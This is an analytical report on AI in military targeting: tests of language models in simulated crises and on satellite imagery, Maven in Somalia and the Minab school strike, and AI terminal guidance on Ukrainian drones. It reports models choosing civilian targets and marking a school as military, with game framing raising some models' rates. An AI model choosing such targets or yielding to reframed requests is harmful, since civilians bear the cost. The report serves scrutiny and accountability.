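Language models are newer to targeting than image recognition is. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that there is a gap in how they are tested, and calls for assessing whether they are fit for purpose under the conditions in which forces use them. The public tests so far do not meet that standard, but they show some of the ways the models go wrong.

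In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) make decisions in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world. Each crisis ran for several turns. Drinkall recorded how often the models chose civilian targets and how often they chose dual-use targets, which have both civilian and military functions. He also tracked a simulated value for the civilian casualties that their choices implied.

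All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

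The models were choosing courses of action, not reading satellite pictures, so poor image recognition cannot explain these results. The results are examples of errors in which the facts are right but the attack is unlawful. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones. The simulations also tested the models alone, without the boards and legal advisers of a real headquarters.

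Current models still propose wrong targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested them on marking targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were artificial and drew on the war in Ukraine. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

The satellite images showed a wall between the school in Minab and the military compound next to it. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The images dated from 2024 and 2025, years after the wall was built, so old imagery did not cause these errors. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous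 weapons.

Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, a Romanian news report, gives the count behind the percentage as 22 of 32 trials. With so few trials, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 per cent, and all the trials concerned a single school. OpenAI's models never marked the school when given ordinary satellite prompts, but they did so in 28 to 41 per cent of cases when the testers presented the task as a game. The wording of a request can therefore change what appears on a target list. Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war, and the test is not evidence that any of these models contributed to the real strike.

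### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Tests of single components cannot show whether more civilians die once a force starts using such software. Shabibi's analysis, published in November 2026 by the monitoring group Airwars, tries to approach that question through US strikes in Somalia. Maven reached the US special forces at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures:

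| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the first two rows) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

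Even the change per strike is uncertain. One in seven is about 9 of 64 strikes, and a little over one in five is 31 to 33 of 153. If the risk of harming civilians had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

The timing suggests another cause. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The military also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Amnesty International, as reported in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, dated the increase to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, and said that the annual rate of attacks had tripled. The US command for Africa counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air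 & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), so the steepest growth seems to have come before Maven arrived.

The looser rules were already in force for about the last nine months of the "before" period. A comparison that starts in December 2017 therefore does not separate the old rules from the new ones, or the new rules from the software.

The death counts are disputed as well. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence, while US forces acknowledge five. The minimum counts in Shabibi's analysis add up to 104 over four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign. His analysis evidently includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has revised its records since. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that using Airwars' data without careful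 caveats can lead to misplaced conclusions about the course of the US campaign.

So the rise does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Maven may have contributed, most plausibly by finding more things to strike, which was one of its purposes. But the figures are equally consistent with Maven making each strike a little safer while looser rules made it more dangerous. Shabibi claims only that he found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and his figures support that. To learn more, researchers would need to know which strikes Maven aided, so they could compare them with unaided strikes under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps that information classified.

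## The Minab school strike

Journalists and investigators have learned far more about the Minab strike than about any of the strikes in Somalia. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. School was in session when the missiles hit, at around 10:45 a.m. according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The missiles appear to have gone where US forces aimed them. The error was in the target list, which still included the school as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

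Anyone can buy the satellite images that show how the site changed over the years. But most of what the public knows about decisions inside US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

Sources differ on the number of dead. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), found no final count four months after the strike. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and firefighters, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*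 (2026). Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports as the total and Egypt Independent reports as the number of children, plus 14 adults. In March, The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 dead. The later and more detailed counts are close, so a total in the upper 150s, including about 120 children, seems best supported.

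### A naval compound becomes a school

The school stood on land that had once been inside the IRGC compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the wall between the two was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis indicates that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, lines for assembly and playground markings. The naval base less than 100 yards away remained in use, so the area did contain a real military target.

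The school was not secret either. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Old entries were a known problem; in Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years out of date.

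Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody changed its entry, so the people choosing targets worked from wrong information even though one part of US intelligence had held the correct information for about seven years. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both databases, did not address them and said in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

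The New York Times reported in June that the targeting staff used images that were seven years old and did not show the school, but the wall, the pitch and the playground markings were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than reported, or they were too coarse to show such details, or the reviewers did not recognise what they saw. Albergotti's sources favour the last explanation, saying that officials missed subtle changes in the imagery. If they are right, a newer image might not have been enough unless someone also compared it with an old one.

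### From the list to the launch

Minab was a deliberate target, so staff could in principle have used the full sequence of checks. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a list compiled by the United States over decades, maintained by Centcom and examined by military lawyers. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article carried by Oman Observer, reports that Centcom officers then created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

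It is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If he is right, the vetting failed to correct a record that commercial satellite images contradicted. Albergotti writes that reviewers usually look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can then have software compare old and new images pixel by pixel. His sources could not say whether anyone requested this for Minab.

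NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the fullest summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that planners sought targets whose loss would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and that IRGC naval sites ranked high. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. A single board working around the clock for five days would have had about seven minutes for each. The workload may have been lighter than this suggests, because several teams can share the work and many entries were already years old, but in this case the age of the entry was the problem.

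Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting fast against targets that appear during combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The usual reason for accepting less thorough checks in dynamic targeting is that the target may escape, which doesn't apply to a building.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. If each reviewer relied on the same old entry, that confidence was little evidence that the classification was correct, just as a second copy of a model is no independent check on the first. The size of the list also mattered, because even with a precision of 99.9 per cent, a list of 1,000 targets would contain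 one false target on average.

The Pentagon had also cut most of a service meant to catch such cases. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under the Biden administration. Bloomberg's sources said Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, though officials thought it could have reduced the risk.

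The weapon was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a position its operators have programmed. Bloomberg reports that two hit the school compound, Drop Site News describes at least two direct hits, and the Associated Press confirmed at least one US missile. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out both a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the base next door. The Pentagon's preliminary finding is consistent with this, since one of the US officials who spoke to The Intercept described a "targeting error" in which the military mistook the school for part of the base. The two inquiries differ sharply over blame, so their agreement here is good evidence that the missiles hit the building US forces aimed at.

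### Rival accounts of AI's part

People suspected AI at once, partly because the strike came days after the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Crootof notes that this timing prompted speculation about Claude. In March, Albergotti wrote that humans were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas analysts had put this fixed site on a list long before. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have exposed it.

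The first part of his argument fits the history of the database. The second is doubtful, given how often Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same school as a military target in Vals AI's test. Software might have caught the error, but that would have depended on the model and on how someone worded the question.

Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation attributed a larger role to AI. It drew on more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials, some of whom were familiar with the Pentagon inquiry. According to NDTV's summary, the officials described a "cascade of preventable failures", one of which was that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. Those personnel expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

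The claim that Maven recommended the school comes from the same officials. They say staff entered the site into the system under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. The Pentagon has not confirmed this, and nobody has published the system's output. If the account is accurate, Maven prioritized a site that staff had already entered, rather than finding the school in a satellite image and mistaking it for a base.

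Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to expect such tools to do things the contracts do not cover. So Palantir may be right about its contract even if officers at Centcom relied on Maven to spot bad data.

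Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed Maven so that it can recheck the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and for errors that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it is not an admission of fault. The new function would have found the 2019 note only if Maven can now read the tool in which the analyst wrote it.

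Albergotti and Bloomberg both report that the record was old, that people had failed to correct it, and that reviewers let it through. They disagree about whether trust in Maven made those people less careful. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to know, since they spoke six months later and some had knowledge of the inquiry. But officials may find it convenient to blame software, and a hurried staff without Maven could have approved the same entry. The reporting is fairly good evidence that Maven carried the error forward, but weak evidence that the school would have escaped attack without Maven.

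No published account describes an AI system deciding on the attack by itself. The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This agrees with Centcom's general description of its procedures but does not show how carefully that person checked. Crootof argues that whether AI took part matters less than how the Pentagon chooses targets. She points out that a study of US operations in Afghanistan, most of which took place before tools like the current Maven existed, found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm.

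### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump at first suggested, without evidence, that Iran had struck the school. By 11 March, officials were telling reporters that a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces responsible. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that two months later Admiral Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress the full investigation was "coming to an end". An official cited in Egypt Independent's report said investigators had given Centcom their findings in April, and attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study.

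In June Trump told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he said on Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The administration has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, have pressed for answers. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target, and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the continuing investigation. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran.

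The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. Its sources said the work had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The 30-day limit would not take effect while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished. The report was still unpublished on 23 October and does not seem to have been released by early November.

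### The UN mission's finding

In a report for the Human Rights Council's September–October session, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission is a group of independent experts whom the council first appointed in 2022. It found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

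The mission went further than a finding of negligence. It said the United States directed the strikes at the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. This is hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Bloomberg's sources described, unless the awareness was general. Senior staff could have known that the database contained many old entries and still have believed this one. Whether such knowledge makes any individual criminally responsible is a separate legal question. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the failure to take feasible precautions broke the law of war even if nobody meant to attack a school.

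Ynet also reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Press accounts of the Pentagon inquiry describe no such intelligence. If it existed, the old record would only partly explain the strike, because someone would also have misjudged where the commander was.

The White House did not answer the findings in detail. Its spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the council.

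### Checks that could have caught the error

The simplest remedy would have been to get the analyst's note into the official database in 2019. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Linking the two systems would have helped only if someone were also responsible for acting on new notes, because staff who reviewed the building did not change its entry.

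In the days before the war, comparing a recent satellite image with an old one, or searching public listings, could have revealed the wall, the entrances and the playground. Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing target entries with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a human. These checks all use information from outside the old entry, whereas another lawyer or commander reading the same folder would have had little reason to object. A civilian-harm specialist might have asked for fresh evidence, but Centcom had one left and more than 1,000 targets to assess, so most entries would have gone without that review.

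Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software can run these checks on every target, which a small staff cannot. But if officers wrongly expected Maven to catch bad data, they could come to rely on a new automated check in the same way, and Centcom would need to test it on sites whose use has changed.

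Better target tracking would not have saved the school, because the building did not move and the missiles already had the position Centcom gave them. More accurate terminal guidance would have brought them closer to the middle of the same building. An operator with live video might have seen children in the yard and called off the attack, but that would have required rechecking whether the building was a military target, which tracking software does not do.

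## AI that follows a target after the strike command

The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to stored coordinates, which works only for a stationary target. To hit a moving vehicle, a weapon needs constantly updated positions. A drone pilot can supply them by watching the drone's video and steering by hand, or onboard software can work them out from the camera picture. Ukraine and Russia both use such software on small attack drones. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera.

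### From the operator's mark to the impact

The operator marks an object in the video, and the software turns that patch of the image into a numerical description of its appearance. Simple trackers compare the pixels more or less directly. Newer ones use a neural network that produces similar numbers for two views of the same object, even if the light or the angle has changed.

The software then predicts where the object will be in the next frame. In the simplest method, an object that has just moved ten pixels to the right will move about ten pixels again:

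predicted position = last position + estimated velocity × time between frames

The software compares patches of the new frame around that point with the stored description and scores the resemblance. The patch with the highest score becomes the object's new position. Terminal guidance steers the drone toward that position, and the process repeats with the next frame. Many trackers also update the stored description as they go, because a lorry that turns a corner soon shows its back instead of its side.

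If no patch scores above a set threshold, the software has lost the object. It can estimate the object's position from its last known motion for a while and search a wider area until something matches the description closely enough. This is called re-acquisition, and it raises the question of whether the weapon is still following a target or selecting one.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept refining the truck's outline. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to focus tracking in ordinary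 cameras.

The stored description covers how the object looks and moves, but not who is in the vehicle or whether the crew is trying to surrender. So if the operator marks a bus, the software follows it as well as it would follow a tank. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, explained in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

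Some systems also recognise classes of object. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that his system had a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and so on. If he set a mark from two or three kilometres out, the software would adjust it to the car. Recognising an object's class does not establish its legal status. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody has solved how to tell a soldier from a civilian. She said this is partly because most of Ukraine's video comes from cheap analogue cameras.

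### Why Ukraine and Russia adopted it

Jamming is the main reason for using AI to follow a target after the strike command. A jammer transmits noise that drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone. According to CSIS, Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot often loses control just as the drone closes in. If the pilot has marked the target from outside that zone, the drone can finish the flight without the link. Larger transmitters disrupt much wider areas, and Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukraine's own drones.

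The link can also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave another cause in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates by satellite, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellites in the last seconds.

Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 28 to 42 metres. A pilot who steers towards the car on the screen is aiming at where it used to be, while software on board the drone works from the current picture. The software also makes the drone easier to fly, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn the automated functions in half an hour to a day.

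Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, which adds to the appeal of automation. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* notes that with automation each operator has fewer decisions to make, and one person could control many drones.

Russia began using target-following software on its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. That year Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. In June 2025 the institute still thought neither side was using AI drones on a large scale.

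Use has grown since. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that in September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy and The Fourth Law announced mass production of an FPV drone with terminal guidance. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 70 systems in use that rely on AI and computer vision, though not all are for terminal guidance. The ministry aims to equip every front-line drone with such functions, so some evidently still lack them.

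Fibre-optic drones are the main alternative to drones that track targets with software. The pilot's signals travel through a thin cable, so there is no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. The Ukrainian and Russian armies both turned to them in 2024 and 2025, while tracking software was still immature. The choice matters for civilians because a pilot with an intact cable can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away, whereas a software-guided drone that has lost its radio link flies on unsupervised.

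### How much more often the drones hit

In a study published in the first half of 2025, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of a strike from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone operators and manufacturers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, later told the Kyiv Independent that the success rate of one brigade using his products had risen from 20 to 80 per cent.

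Estimates of how often manually piloted drones hit their targets vary widely. Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy, a US news site, that only about 10 per cent do. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a much higher figure, which an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024.

| Success or hit rate | What it covers | Who supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–15% | Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
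| 30–50% | The same missions with highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| 30–50% | Manually controlled drones in 2024 | Unnamed official, in GZERO Media |
| About 10% | Human-controlled attack drones | Azhnyuk, in WhoWhatWhy |
| 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | Drones without and with autonomous navigation | CSIS, from interviews |
| 20%, rising to 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade | Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent |

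The two similar improvements reported may not be independent, because Azhnyuk, who sells the product, was one of the people CSIS interviewed. Neither comes from a controlled comparison. A brigade that receives new equipment early may have better pilots, or may use the equipment mainly against large vehicles in the open. A rate of 80 per cent would be about twice a baseline of 30 to 50 per cent, rather than four times.

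The success rate also depends on which drones count as attempts. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer said crews struggled even to get small drones within range of a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. If 40 of every 100 drones go down before the pilot can mark a target, even perfect terminal guidance gives a success rate of 60 per cent. A rate of 80 per cent is easier to believe if the count starts when the pilot marks a target.

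The same manufacturer, who had tested such drones for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Euromaidan Press reported the same weakness in the fourth year of the war. But CSIS says VGI-9, a widely used system, can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h. These accounts may differ partly because of when they were written, since developers update the software often. Azhnyuk says his newer software recognises a vehicle as it passes through shadow or a line of trees, where older software that tracked a set of pixels would lose it.

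A large improvement is plausible, at least against visible vehicles within range, because the software removes the most common point of failure. Mex said that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away. The size of the improvement remains uncertain. "Success" can also be defined loosely, since CSIS's interviewees expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at a chosen point on a tank. A success rate of 80 per cent does not show what the other 20 per cent hit.

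### Why the makers leave the choice to a person

Ukraine's defence ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. Military Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to said it followed the same rule. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center said the operator always gives the command for the strike "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow".

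Other makers doubt that the software is reliable enough. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that Tesla had worked on self-driving cars for ten years with enormous resources and still had no product that people could fully trust. A small drone also has a weak onboard computer, and it cannot use more powerful ones in a data centre once its link has failed. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error during a long unsupervised flight could endanger the army's own troops as well as civilians. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones, which spend hours over Russian cities, choose their own targets.

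Most of these reasons are practical, so they will weaken if the software improves. The Fourth Law is already developing automatic targeting as a step towards full autonomy. Ukraine also has a diplomatic reason to stress human control. Robert Hamilton, a retired US Army officer, told WhoWhatWhy that videos of strikes on civilians could cause Ukraine problems with its allies. The statements by the makers and the ministry are good evidence of official policy but weaker evidence of what every unit does.

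Accounts of the Hornet differ. Zhluktenko describes a person marking the target. Nick Brown, a weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), describes launching hundreds of the drones towards a general area and using AI to direct them onto targets as they find them. The drone may be able to do both.

### How tracking goes wrong

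Manufacturers publish little about how their trackers fail, but academic researchers publish more. Academic trackers usually follow animals, pedestrians or other drones, but they face many of the same difficulties. *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking*, a 2026 benchmark for tracking from drones, labels its videos with 19 kinds of difficulty, including partial and total occlusion (something hides the target), cluttered backgrounds, blur and objects that look like the target. In infrared video, a target can also fade into surroundings that are about as warm as it is, which the benchmark calls thermal crossover.

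A tracker that updates its stored description of the target can **drift to the background** if parts of the background gradually get into that description. If a few pixels of a wall get into the description of a car, the wall scores slightly higher in the next frame, and over many frames the tracker may move from the car to the wall. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker that followed a white rabbit through nearly half of a video and then lost it against an avalanche, in a scene that is also hard for human viewers.

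The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. Its tracker may have drifted from the vehicle to the background, although a steering fault could look much the same in the footage.

**A switch to a similar object.** When two white vans pass each other, both match the stored description, and the tracker may follow the wrong one afterwards. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that look-alikes occasionally led its tracker to a position that was "incorrect but visually plausible". This kind of error is hard to detect from the score, which stays high throughout. Cluttered backgrounds can also contain look-alikes. In one scene in *EECTracker* (2026), background structures caused two rival trackers to raise false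 alarms for nearly half of the drones they were following. That scene was chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so it does not indicate how often such errors occur.

Newer trackers are good at telling a target from some look-alikes. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) tested one on a small commercial drone that had to follow a person in black and ignore a person in red. It did not switch to the person in red even when only that person was in view. Soldiers in the same uniform would be much harder to tell apart, as would a pickup truck carrying fighters and a farmer's truck of the same model.

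**Wrong re-acquisition.** The longer a target is hidden, the less accurate the prediction of its position becomes. *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) shows that recovery can work well under easy conditions. A camera on a four-legged robot tracked a tiny drone while a person repeatedly walked between them. The person blocked the view 36 times for more than half a second each, and the tracker recovered every time, including after the longest gap of 2.78 seconds.

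The hidden drone drifted at only about 0.14 metres per second, mostly along the camera's line of sight, so its position in the picture barely changed. A car at 50 km/h would travel 39 metres in the same 2.78 seconds and could turn off the road. The drone also drifted by up to half a metre while its own sensors registered only 8 centimetres. A weapon that uses its own error estimate to decide how far to search could therefore cover too small an area.

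The stored appearance of a target may also be out of date after a long absence. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* found that its tracker sometimes resumed in the wrong place when a target had been gone for a long time or came back from an unexpected direction. In the two-person study, one older method stopped when the target stayed hidden, and another planned a wrong route around the obstacle. For a weapon over a populated area, stopping may be safer than continuing with an error, provided the drone then comes down somewhere harmless.

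**Decoys.** Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. If the pilot marks a decoy, the tracker can work perfectly and still guide the drone to it. CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition, but also credits AI with countering them. An engineer at The Fourth Law told WhoWhatWhy that its system could distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank, but gave no test results. A strike on a decoy mostly wastes a drone, but it can harm civilians if the decoy is near homes.

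These errors still appear in research published in 2025 and 2026, and a high matching score does not rule them out. But we can't estimate from these results how often a military drone hits the wrong object, because none of the research trackers is a weapon and papers tend to show failures from unusually difficult scenes.

### An invented example of lost locks

In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 1,000 drone strikes, and the operator chooses a lawful target in each. The software loses its lock on the target in 100 strikes. It locks on again in 60 of those, but in 12 of the 60 it locks onto a different object.

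| What happens (invented) | Strikes |
| --- | --- |
| The software reports an unbroken lock | 900 |
| It loses the target and re-acquires it | 48 |
| It loses the target and re-acquires a different object | 12 |
| It loses the target and re-acquires nothing | 40 |

In this example, 1.2 per cent of strikes ended in a wrong re-acquisition, but one re-acquisition in five was wrong. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether a drone should be allowed to re-acquire a target at all.

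If the army forbade re-acquisition, it would avoid the 12 wrong objects but give up 48 correct recoveries. A stricter matching threshold might be a better compromise. If it cut re-acquisitions from 60 to 40, of which 4 were wrong, the army would lose 12 correct recoveries and avoid 8 wrong ones. Whether that is worth it depends on where the drones fly. In an empty field, a wrong object may be a bush or a wreck, but on a road with ordinary traffic, half of the 12 wrong objects might be civilian cars.

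A pilot needs working video to see that the drone is following a wrong object and turn it away, and these drones rely on the software most when the link has failed. If the link still worked in a third of the re-acquisitions, the pilots could see only about 4 of the 12 errors, with a few seconds to react to each.

The 40 drones that found nothing are also dangerous, because they still carry explosives and come down somewhere. The software could also have moved to a look-alike during some of the 900 unbroken locks without registering a loss. If that happened in only 1 per cent of them, it would add 9 wrong objects to the 12 that re-acquisition produced.

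### Civilians who arrive after the strike command

A strike can harm civilians even when the tracking is flawless. Suppose the operator marks an armoured vehicle on an empty street, the link to the drone fails, and a family car then pulls up beside the target. The armoured vehicle still looks the same, so its matching score does not change and the drone continues.

The further away the operator locks on, the more time there is for such a change. Litnarovych, citing a British military broadcaster in May 2026, describes Ukrainian drones that use machine vision for the final several hundred metres. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about 25 metres. CSIS describes another system that can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres. At the same speed, that would take 108 seconds, long enough to walk about 150 metres. Locking on from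 further away helps against jamming, but it also means more time passes between the operator's last look at the scene and the strike.

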